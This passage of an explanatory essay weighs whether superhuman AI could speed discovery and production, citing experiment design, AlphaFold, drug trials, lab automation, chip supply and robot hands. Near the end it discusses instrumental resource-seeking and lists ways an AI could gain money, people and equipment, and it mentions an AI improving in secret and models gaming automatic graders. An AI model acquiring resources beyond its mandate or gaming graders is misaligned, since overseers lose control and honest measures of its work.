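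No amount of reasoning can beat this limit for a given experiment. If D is zero, as with the apple and the accelerating spaceship, no number of observations can settle the question. If D is very small, the number needed can be impractically large. Suppose Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple differ by one part in a billion, roughly the size of relativistic effects at the Earth's surface, and each frame measures the acceleration with a random error of 1 percent. An observer would need about 900 trillion frames to tell the theories apart, or about a million years of video at 30 frames a second.

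But a more intelligent researcher may choose a better experiment. Replacing a test where the predictions are 50 and 51 percent with one where they are 50 and 90 percent reduces the number of observations needed from 23,000 to nine. Einstein made this kind of improvement when he calculated that the sun should bend starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory suggested. Astronomers could then test his theory with photographs of a few stars, although they still needed telescopes, an expedition and an eclipse.

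The formula assumes that the observer begins with no preference between the hypotheses. Someone who already has good reason to favor the correct one needs less new evidence, and an AI that has read the whole scientific literature would often be in that position.

### Proteins

In biology, a computer program has replaced a great many measurements. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Measuring one shape in the lab could take months or years. In the scenario Kelly quoted on The Technium in 2008, a superhuman AI solved the problem of predicting these shapes for artificial proteins in a few hours. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved it for natural proteins, predicting many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

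Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because science needs large numbers of experiments. Sceptics can cite AlphaFold in support of this view, because it relied on about half a century of earlier experiments. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories have contributed measured structures since the early 1970s, and which held around 194,000 of them by the early 2020s.

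People who expect more from intelligence can answer that the measurements already existed, but for years nobody could use them this well. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand for every structure that laboratories had measured. Some are unreliable, and researchers still check important ones by experiment, but the saving is much larger than the modest one premise 4 allows.

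AlphaFold is good evidence that thought can replace further measurements when people have already made many of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about questions with little relevant data, such as how cells age, which was one of Kelly's examples. It also did only part of what the scenario required, because knowing the shape of each protein may not be enough to tell whether a set of them will assemble into a working machine.

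Nobody knows how many measured protein structures a much better thinker would have needed. It might have managed with a tenth as many, or even with none, since physicists already know the laws that determine how a protein folds and it could have used them to simulate the atoms.

### When a simulation can replace a measurement

A simulation can replace a measurement if people know the relevant laws and the starting conditions, and have enough computing power. Tsiolkovsky's calculation for rockets met all three requirements. A simulation of a new drug in a human body does not meet them, because nobody knows everything that happens in a cell. Kelly expects people will one day simulate cells, but says they will have to test the simulations against real cells.

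Even when the laws are known exactly, working out their consequences may take too much computing. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern, quotes Naam's example of chemistry. Chemists began using computers in the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing, yet many chemical problems are still too hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a trillion times as much computing can handle a problem a million times as large. For one standard method of calculating a molecule's energy accurately, the work grows with the seventh power, so the same increase allows a molecule only about 52 times as large. In an exact simulation of quantum particles on an ordinary computer, each additional particle at least doubles the work, so the same increase adds at most about 40 particles.

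Forecasting a chaotic system, such as the weather, is difficult mainly because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Better thinking could not provide that accuracy without better instruments. But many questions can be answered without a detailed forecast. For example, an engineer can calculate how strong a roof should be without knowing when the next storm will come.

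Naam doubted that AI would quickly become far more intelligent, because the computation needed to make it so rises steeply. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build only a mind 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that intelligence could still end up far above the human level even with diminishing returns.

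Gwern's broader reply is that these computing demands usually apply to exact answers in the worst cases, which people rarely need. For example, the traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Solving it exactly can be practically impossible when there are many cities, but a computer found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Similarly, Naam had described some forms of protein folding as exponentially hard, but AlphaFold avoided simulating every atom by learning from proteins that laboratories had already measured. People can also sometimes change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that navigates poorly can do its job.

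Gwern adds that a small advantage can be enough to win. In 2016, the best chess program was rated about 3,358, and Carlsen's record was 2,882. The difference implies that the program would score about 94 percent against him in a single game and win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Similarly, a company that plans its deliveries 1 or 2 percent more efficiently than its rivals may gradually take their business.

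This is a good answer to the claim that the difficulty of computing makes AI harmless, because an AI can beat people without solving impossible problems, which people cannot solve either. It is weaker where there is no opponent. A slightly better chess player wins nearly every match, but a slightly better simulation of a cell may still be too poor to replace an experiment. Gwern also suggests that an AI could use more computers. That would help, but computers are physical inputs that the AI would first have to buy, build or take.

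## The time that experiments and practice take

A thinker who needs fewer experiments still has to wait for the results of those they run, and this waiting is Kelly's main argument against thinkism. On The Technium, he accepts that people could build a machine smarter than themselves and that it would speed up science, as ordinary computers already have. But he doesn't expect instant discoveries, even in the first year after it appears.

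Kelly's main example is living things. Most experiments on them take days, months or years, and he thinks conquering death would take many generations of such experiments. He also denies that an AI could think about every past nuclear experiment and come up with working fusion in a day. Like Amodei, he thinks far smarter particle physicists would still depend on colliders.

In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument on The Technium, Kelly lists other things that help to solve problems, including data, experience, creativity and persistence. Yudkowsky would probably count creativity as part of intelligence, as he does charm. Data and experience are harder to count that way, because someone has to gather them, which takes time.

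Kelly's examples, experiments on cells and experiments in colliders, are slow for different reasons. The Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, forms and breaks up in far less than a billionth of a second. Physicists predicted it in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, because they had to wait for a powerful enough collider, which people might have built sooner with more money or better engineering. But if a cell takes a day to divide, a laboratory has to wait that day however much money it has.

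### Which waits can get shorter

Researchers can shorten delays caused by queues for equipment, badly chosen experiments or running one trial at a time, but not the time an effect needs to appear. Drug trials involve both kinds of delay.

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Generative AI identified the protein to block and designed the molecule that blocks it, according to a trial report cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The first patient in its final-stage trial took a dose in September 2026, and the main results should arrive around October 2029. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for only one year, so the other two years are presumably spent mostly on finding about 320 patients and analysing the results. The trial has 47 centers, with about seven patients each. Ten times as many centers might finish recruiting in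 a few months, but the results would still take more than a year because the trial measures the drug's effect over a year.

Two trials of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that its developer improved with AI, have a similar timetable. Each needs 786 people. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, enrollment should finish in the first half of 2028, and the main results should follow within about a year. Recruitment should therefore take at least two of the roughly three years.

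An AI that was extremely good at organising could make the rentosertib trial up to three times as fast without changing what it measures. A better drug might also need a smaller trial. To save more time, researchers would have to measure something that changes sooner. In an earlier trial of rentosertib with 71 patients, 12 weeks were enough to see a difference. Lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo.

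An early improvement may not last, so doctors can rely on it only if someone has shown that it predicts later health. Showing this takes at least one study that lasts until the later outcome appears, unless old medical records already contain the answer. A more intelligent researcher might find many such answers in old records, though presumably not for a treatment unlike any tried before.

### Choosing better without testing faster

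Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model of research to work out how much time better choices could save. An agent has a pool of untested hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would turn out to be useful. With probability β, the agent picks the most useful one. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. β represents the agent's intelligence, and the chance that its next test succeeds is:

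π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. A more intelligent agent is faster only because it wastes fewer tests, so its advantage over a less intelligent one is:

speed-up = π(β of the better agent) / π(β of the worse agent)

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful, so r is 0.1. An agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91 percent of its tests and an agent with a β of 0.1 in 19 percent, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. If each test takes a month, the first agent waits about five weeks on average for a success, and the second waits more than five months.

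The advantage is smaller when useful hypotheses are common. If half of all hypotheses are useful, the better agent is only 1.7 times as fast, because random guesses often succeed. If hardly any are useful, the speed-up approaches 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

Luuk also simulated longer searches, in which agents had to confirm some hypotheses before they could test others. The table shows the average time they took to make all the progress they could in four of the settings. A test takes one unit of time in the first three settings and 100 units in the physical one.

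| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Speed-up from β = 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no duds added | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three duds per real hypothesis | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Little knowledge, nine duds per real hypothesis, digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Little knowledge, nine duds per real hypothesis, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |

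In the model, even the perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, and more intelligence cannot lower either minimum. Most of the difference comes from the slower physical tests, although Luuk also made the physical problem somewhat more complicated.

But 902 units is only about nine tests. Done one after another, they would take nine years if each took a year, like the treatment in the rentosertib trial, or nine days if each took a day, as some experiments with bacteria do. How much the minimum matters therefore depends on how long the important tests take.

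Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are wrong, but finding out which ones are wrong in the physical world takes slow experiments. Luuk accepts that software is an exception, because a program can test ideas quickly even when most fail.

The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence and is not a finding about AI. β is a probability, so it cannot be higher than 1, and an agent that starts at 0.1 can never become more than ten times as fast. Luuk's agent with a β of 0.9 was up to 82 times as fast as one with a β of 0.0009, which chose almost entirely at random. Nobody seems to have measured β for human scientists, and it isn't obvious how anyone could, so the model gives no estimate of how much faster than people an AI would be.

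It also leaves out two important ways of saving time. One is to run several tests at once. If the agent with a 19 percent chance of success ran ten independent tests at a time, each round would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success, nearly as good as the better agent's single test. Having many laboratories can therefore make up for a lot of poor judgement. Luuk replies that parallel tests do not make any single test shorter, and that researchers often need one result before they can plan the next test. The second point applies to the nine tests only if each depends on the one before. If none did, nine laboratories could finish them all in 100 units.

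Researchers could also shorten the search by inventing a faster test. Luuk admits that the simulation ignores this possibility, but argues that researchers would have to check a new method at the old speed. However, they would only have to do this once. Suppose they need two ordinary tests, which take 200 units, to establish a method that cuts every later test to 10 units. Nine more tests then take 90 units, so the whole search takes 290 units instead of 900.

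### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug development is a search in which most candidates fail. AIAIAI.FYI gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States:

| Stage | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
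| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the shares gives a success rate of about 6 percent. A perfect judge of drugs could therefore produce the same number of successes from about a sixteenth as many candidates, which would save a lot of money and spare many patients from useless drugs. A company that tries one drug after another would also reach its first success much sooner, but each successful drug would still spend years in trials.

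No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by autumn 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the decision. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, though its head of research is reluctant to call the result an AI drug.

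In the final trials, about 70 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The decision on approval will come six or seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. That is about 20 times as long as the drug took to show its benefit, though some of the time was needed to look for rarer or slower side effects.

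*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI-discovered drugs had reached trials by July 2026. Those that had were more likely than other drugs to succeed in Phase 1, but this advantage might not hold in later phases, which test whether a drug works. One AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial.

Even a very good drug designed by a 2026 model could hardly have finished its trials by now, so the lack of approvals doesn't show that AI designs bad drugs. The delay does support Kelly's argument, because the companies designed these drugs with the help of AI and still had to test them at the usual speed.

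### Automated laboratories

AI has sped up the stages of research that come before an experiment. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. These systems took hours to review literature, refine hypotheses and interpret data, work that would typically take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, which researchers then have to test like any other treatment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that such systems raise for policymakers and science funders.

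Some scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44 percent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and collecting data, and 41 percent reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. The researchers recruited people through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, and even in this group only a minority reported each change.

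Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Checking is easier in mathematics, where a proof either follows the rules or does not, than in biology, where someone may have to make a protein and test it in a living system.

Scientists also use AI mostly for work at a desk. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. By Amdahl's law, faster reading and writing can save no more time than these tasks took before. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98 percent still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were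 probably more hopeful than most.

Robots could reduce the backlog by running experiments day and night. A technician who completes one eight-hour experiment each weekday finishes five a week, while a robot could finish 21. But if a culture of cells takes three days to grow, a robot can start more cultures but can't make them grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still works for only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

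### Skills that need real problems

Experience also takes time. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI could take over all AI research inside a data center and still not become good at most other things, such as managing a large company or designing military drones. Reed says that nobody gets good at much without practice, and that practice requires a supply of real problems.

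Reed thinks AI developers already train their models one skill at a time. Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI, says an engineer spends about a week building an exercise to correct a single failure in a leading model. If skills spread easily between fields, developers presumably would not need so many separate exercises.

According to Reed, the necessary data do not exist for most skills. The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate or raise money, but few records of the steps people took and how each one turned out. Reed compares training on such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because programmers have published enormous amounts of code, which is the work itself.

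Reed gives two reasons why simulations cannot supply what is missing. The first is that the AI could not tell whether it was really getting better. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming test. An AI that trained against such graders might keep raising its scores while its work hardly improved.

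The second reason is that some information does not exist until people act. A restaurant owner can guess which dishes customers will like, but customers may not know themselves until they see the menu and the prices. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, and finds that the plans usually fail soon after the other players start moving.

The political scientist Fukuyama makes a similar claim about physical products in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. Designers have always tried something, watched it fail and changed it, and he thinks no superintelligence could simulate real materials well enough to avoid this process. His claim goes too far, because a simulation only has to be good enough to rule out bad designs, and engineers already use simulations that way. Fewer failed prototypes would mean less waiting, though probably still some.

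### Learning faster on the job

One reply is that future AI systems will need much less practice. People learn a new job from far fewer examples than language models seem to need, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. Reed answers that even an enormous improvement achieves nothing without relevant data. There is usually some, however. Someone opening a first restaurant has eaten in restaurants, handled money and dealt with difficult people. How much an AI could learn from such loosely related experience is an open question, and Reed has seen no convincing evidence that today's training methods produce skills that transfer this widely.

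Another reply is that an AI could leave the data center without the skills it needs and learn them on the job. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a good learner in isolation, because its designers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which version learned best. He points out that evolution had such a set. But that set did not include flying aircraft or writing software, and people learn to do both, so varied practice problems may be enough even if they don't resemble the AI's eventual work.

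Copies of an AI might also pool what they learn. If 10,000 copies each worked for one day, they would have about 27 years of experience between them. They could learn a great deal about how customers complain, but not whether a restaurant will survive its first winter, which takes months to find out.

Reed's argument is strongest against the scenario where an AI improves in secret and then emerges able to do everything. It applies less to an AI that many businesses already use, because each business that agrees to share its data can give it real problems to work on. Reed accepts this, and expects superintelligence to come from wide use of AI across the economy. He adds that an AI company could also build its own factories and record people working there, but that this would take a lot of time and money.

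### Knowing about laboratory work and doing it

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested how well AI systems decide which experiment to do next, a skill that comes largely from experience. They took 20 decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories. For each one, they gave the AI the records that existed at the time, asked it to choose the next step, and graded its answer on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria.

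The systems were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. This fits Reed's distinction between knowing about a task and being able to do it. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so some choices that received low marks may have been reasonable alternatives. GPT-6 Astra typically decided in five minutes, but a poor choice of experiment can waste weeks.

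Manual skills also take practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biological procedures without human guidance. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

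With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On one of the easier tasks, 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the other group succeeded, a difference that might be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

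Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the advice had often been wrong. The participants' lack of hands-on training was therefore not the only possible explanation for their failures. On one task, only 12 of the 56 people with AI help who appeared to have chosen the right materials succeeded. Most seemed to have failed at the manual work, but only 29 had used a plan that could have worked by their last attempt.

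The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger benefit. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to carry it out, although they had eight weeks and could try as often as they liked.

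## The materials, energy and equipment behind a tool

The novices in that trial worked in a laboratory that other people had built and stocked. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that building a new tool takes equipment, materials and energy as well as thought. People easily overlook these inputs until they try to make an ordinary product without buying any of its parts.

### A toaster from raw materials

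Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried to copy a cheap electric toaster. The original cost £3.94 and came apart into 404 pieces, according to The Marginalian (2011). His rules, listed in The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, were that his toaster had to look and work like the one in the shop and that he had to make all of it himself from raw materials. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* reports that the project took nine months and cost £1,187.54, which is about 300 times the shop price.

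Estimates of the number of materials in the original toaster range from 36 to about a hundred. Thwaites used only five, which Dezeen lists as iron for the grill, copper for the plug and wires, nickel for the heating elements, mica for their cores, and plastic for the case and insulation.

He first tried to smelt iron using a 15th-century method, in a furnace he built with a chimney pot and a leaf blower, but the metal shattered when he hammered it. He then found a 2001 patent for smelting iron ore with microwaves. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* reports that he went through three microwave ovens and consulted a professor of mineral processing before he had enough iron. He extracted copper from puddles in Wales by electrolysis. For the plastic, he first thought of asking BP for crude oil but later turned to plastic waste, according to Next Nature's *How to grow your own toaster* (2009).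 When he plugged the toaster in, the heating element melted.

In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2010) had meant to use only pre-industrial tools but soon decided this was impossible. He points out that he was in a sense already cheating when he took a train or looked something up on Wikipedia.

Some of Thwaites's failures came from inexperience. Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* quotes him as saying that he would probably have managed the old method with a few more attempts. A good metallurgist would have needed fewer, so better thinking could have saved much of the nine months, but the work would still have required the ore and the heat. Thwaites doubts that one person could build a smartphone in a lifetime, even with perfect knowledge. This is a guess about one person working alone, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can direct thousands of people.

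A reader of his website objected that anyone who just wanted toast would put bread in a cast-iron pan. This is a fair point about premise 2, because a better thinker may reach the same goal with much simpler equipment. But an AI cannot itself run on simple equipment, and the equipment it needs is among the hardest in the world to make.

### What an advanced chip needs

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. TSMC and Samsung manufacture them using machines from the Dutch company ASML, as Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* notes. The chips are made from silicon with only about one foreign atom per billion. Over several months, the factory builds circuits on the silicon in dozens of layers by repeatedly coating the surface, exposing it to a pattern of light and etching away unwanted material.

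The finest chip patterns need ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so ASML's machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the lasers, and they have many suppliers of their own. Each machine uses roughly a megawatt of electricity, and a large factory has many machines.

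New factories take years. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, although it was already making the same kind of chip in Taiwan. Factories in Taiwan usually take less time to build, so better organisation could evidently save some of this time.

AI developers need huge numbers of these chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers. The leading ones contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. To run more copies of itself, an AI would therefore depend on the same factories and power stations as everyone else, though better software might let it run more copies on each chip.

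### Plenty of power, too few chips

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and can draw on China's abundant energy. Cottier and Bye estimated the data center's computing capacity for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that it had about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much capacity.

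Huawei has both worse chips and fewer of them. Its main chip does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do about 2.5 times. If Horinger had 113,000 of the newer chips and enough power to run them, it would have the capacity of about 283,000 H100s, 3.5 times what it has now. Colossus 2 would still have four times that.

Huawei as a whole is in a similar position to its Horinger site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. They attribute much of the gap to US export controls, so Huawei's engineers can know exactly which machine would help and still be unable to get it.

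The bottleneck is also likely to move. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips rely on) as Huawei. By 2028 that gap should narrow to 11 times as Chinese factories produce more, but Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte should grow from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

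Better thinking would help with some of this. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs, unstable and poorly documented. A very able programmer could presumably fix these problems without new machines. Huawei also plans to improve its chips by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip designed this way will not arrive until 2030.

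Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, think China's boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI. They may be right if chips become plentiful, because power would then be the bottleneck and China could run more chips than its rivals. So far, though, cheap power has not been enough. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes how China put data centers in its western regions, where energy was cheap and the climate cool, and ended up with computing capacity it could not use and planned to sell.

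### Human and robot hands

An agent needs equipment to act as well as equipment to think. People do much of their physical work with their hands, which engineers have found very hard to copy. Most of the figures below come from the newsletter Construction Physics, as quoted in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The figures for the finest detail come from Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

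| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 20 kg for an average man | 9 kg (NASA's Robonaut 2), 4 kg (Shadow hand) |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 17 and 94 sensors in two models |
| Finest spatial detail | 2.8 to 3.5 mm | 0.03 to 0.1 mm with camera-based fingertips |

Robots have overtaken people on the last measure, which for people is the smallest gap at which a still fingertip can feel two separate points. But people can also distinguish textures that differ by only a few nanometres. The strength figures may be out of date, since Robonaut 2 is from around 2010, but according to Communications of the ACM, robot hands still lag behind human hands in precision, strength and versatility. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

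Inference Magazine argues that greater intelligence would speed up the development of better artificial hands but could not do all of it. For instance, an AI might work out where to put the sensors in a hand's skin, but a simulation would be an imperfect test of whether the skin could survive a month of heavy use.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

More than five million industrial robots work in factories, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most of them repeat a few movements in spaces engineers have arranged for them. A general-purpose robot would have to handle unfamiliar rooms and objects.

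In September 2026, the California company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco area, where it had them tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. The robots succeeded in 56 percent of the trials.

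*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that an otherwise identical model not first trained on Figure's large collection of human behavior data had a success rate of only 9 percent. The results show rapid progress, but Figure had trained the robots on all three tasks in other places, so the test shows that they can handle new homes and objects, not new kinds of work. The results also support Reed's view that skill depends on a supply of relevant experience.

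*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have encountered before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data. A partial exception is a model from the company Physical Intelligence that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained for the task.

A reader of Inference Magazine's article suggested that a very able AI could avoid the training problem. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so the AI could presumably do the same and steer existing robots. This is a good reply if the robots' main weakness is their software, but better control would not strengthen their grip or supply more of them. Companies shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count by Counterpoint Research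 in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Even an AI that controlled all of them perfectly would have fewer pairs of hands than a medium-sized town, so at first it would have to rely mostly on people.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Two writers who worry about powerful AI base an argument on something very like premise 2. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that computing and physical action both require matter, energy, space and time, so an agent can achieve almost any goal better with more of them. Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called gathering resources an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. For example, more computer chips could help a machine achieve goals as different as curing a disease and winning at chess.

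Omohundro and Bostrom agree with the sceptics that an agent needs physical inputs. If thought alone were enough, a machine would have little reason to seek anything more. Unlike the sceptics, they expect a very able agent to go and get these inputs.

An agent with a modest goal may have little reason to gather many resources. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources to check its count, but he assumes that those resources take no effort to get. If each check halves the remaining doubt, ten checks reduce it to about a thousandth of its original level, and an eleventh is hardly worth the effort. Whether an agent has reason to gather a great deal therefore depends on its goal and on how hard the resources are to get.

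An AI without a body could get materials, energy and equipment legally in several ways. It could earn money by selling software, designs or advice, then buy computing time or order parts from a workshop. It could hire people to assemble the parts and run experiments. It could also persuade an investor to pay for a factory, or a laboratory's owner to lend the laboratory. Since an AI generally cannot own property or sign contracts in its own name, a person or company would have to do so for it and could refuse.

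Earning enough for a large project takes time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a cost of $6.4 billion for the part of the Horinger site now in operation. An AI making a profit of $10 million a day would need 640 days to save that much, slightly longer than the 20 months between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first building. Persuading investors could be much quicker, because they sometimes give billions of dollars to a company that has a convincing plan but no factory. Of the ways to raise money, this is probably the one where intelligence helps most, though the money can still only buy things that exist.

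### An economy full of tools

The toaster suggests a strong objection to premise 2. Thwaites chose to work without an economy in which other people had already mined the ore and built the factories, but an AI would have that economy from the start. Anyone can buy a toaster for £3.94 without knowing how to smelt iron. By the same reasoning, the long chain of companies behind a chip is not an obstacle to a customer, because each company knows its part of the work and does it for pay. An AI could buy a chip without knowing how to polish ASML's mirrors.

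Vinding replies that even the largest technology companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely. This is true, but they have still become very powerful. Dependence holds an agent back only if its suppliers cannot or will not provide what it wants.

The objection defeats a strong version of premise 2, that an AI would have to build its equipment from nothing. A weaker version still holds, because the world's existing capacity is finite, already in use and owned by others. According to Cottier and Bye, Horinger alone had taken about 11 percent of all the chips of its main type that Huawei had sold. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has no chips to spare for customers abroad. An AI that wanted a large share of Huawei's chips would have to outbid the existing buyers or persuade them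 to give up their places in the queue.

A buyer with enough money can gather a lot of equipment in one place quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and rose from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s to 300,000 in the first ten months. Some of this growth came from new chips and some presumably from companies putting more of the available chips in one place. An AI that needed 1 percent of the world's new chips could perhaps get them within months by paying more than its rivals. If it needed twice as many as the world's factories can make, somebody would have to build more factories, however much it offered to pay.

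## How fast machines could multiply physical production

According to the second half of premise 4, greater cognitive ability could not quickly provide more factories, mines and power stations. Many who reject this predict an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, and physical production keeps accelerating.

### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

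Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how to do it better. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, for instance, so that an AI could follow their work and advise them. Forethought estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a twelvefold increase that Forethought rounds to ten. The note's forum version gives the timescale as "within a few years".

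This estimate seems too high. The best companies are about three times as productive as the average one, but part of that lead may come from better workers and newer machines, so the calculation may count some advantages twice. It also ignores the limits set by equipment. A steelworks with superb workers still has the same furnaces, and it cannot make ten times as much steel unless most of them were idle before.

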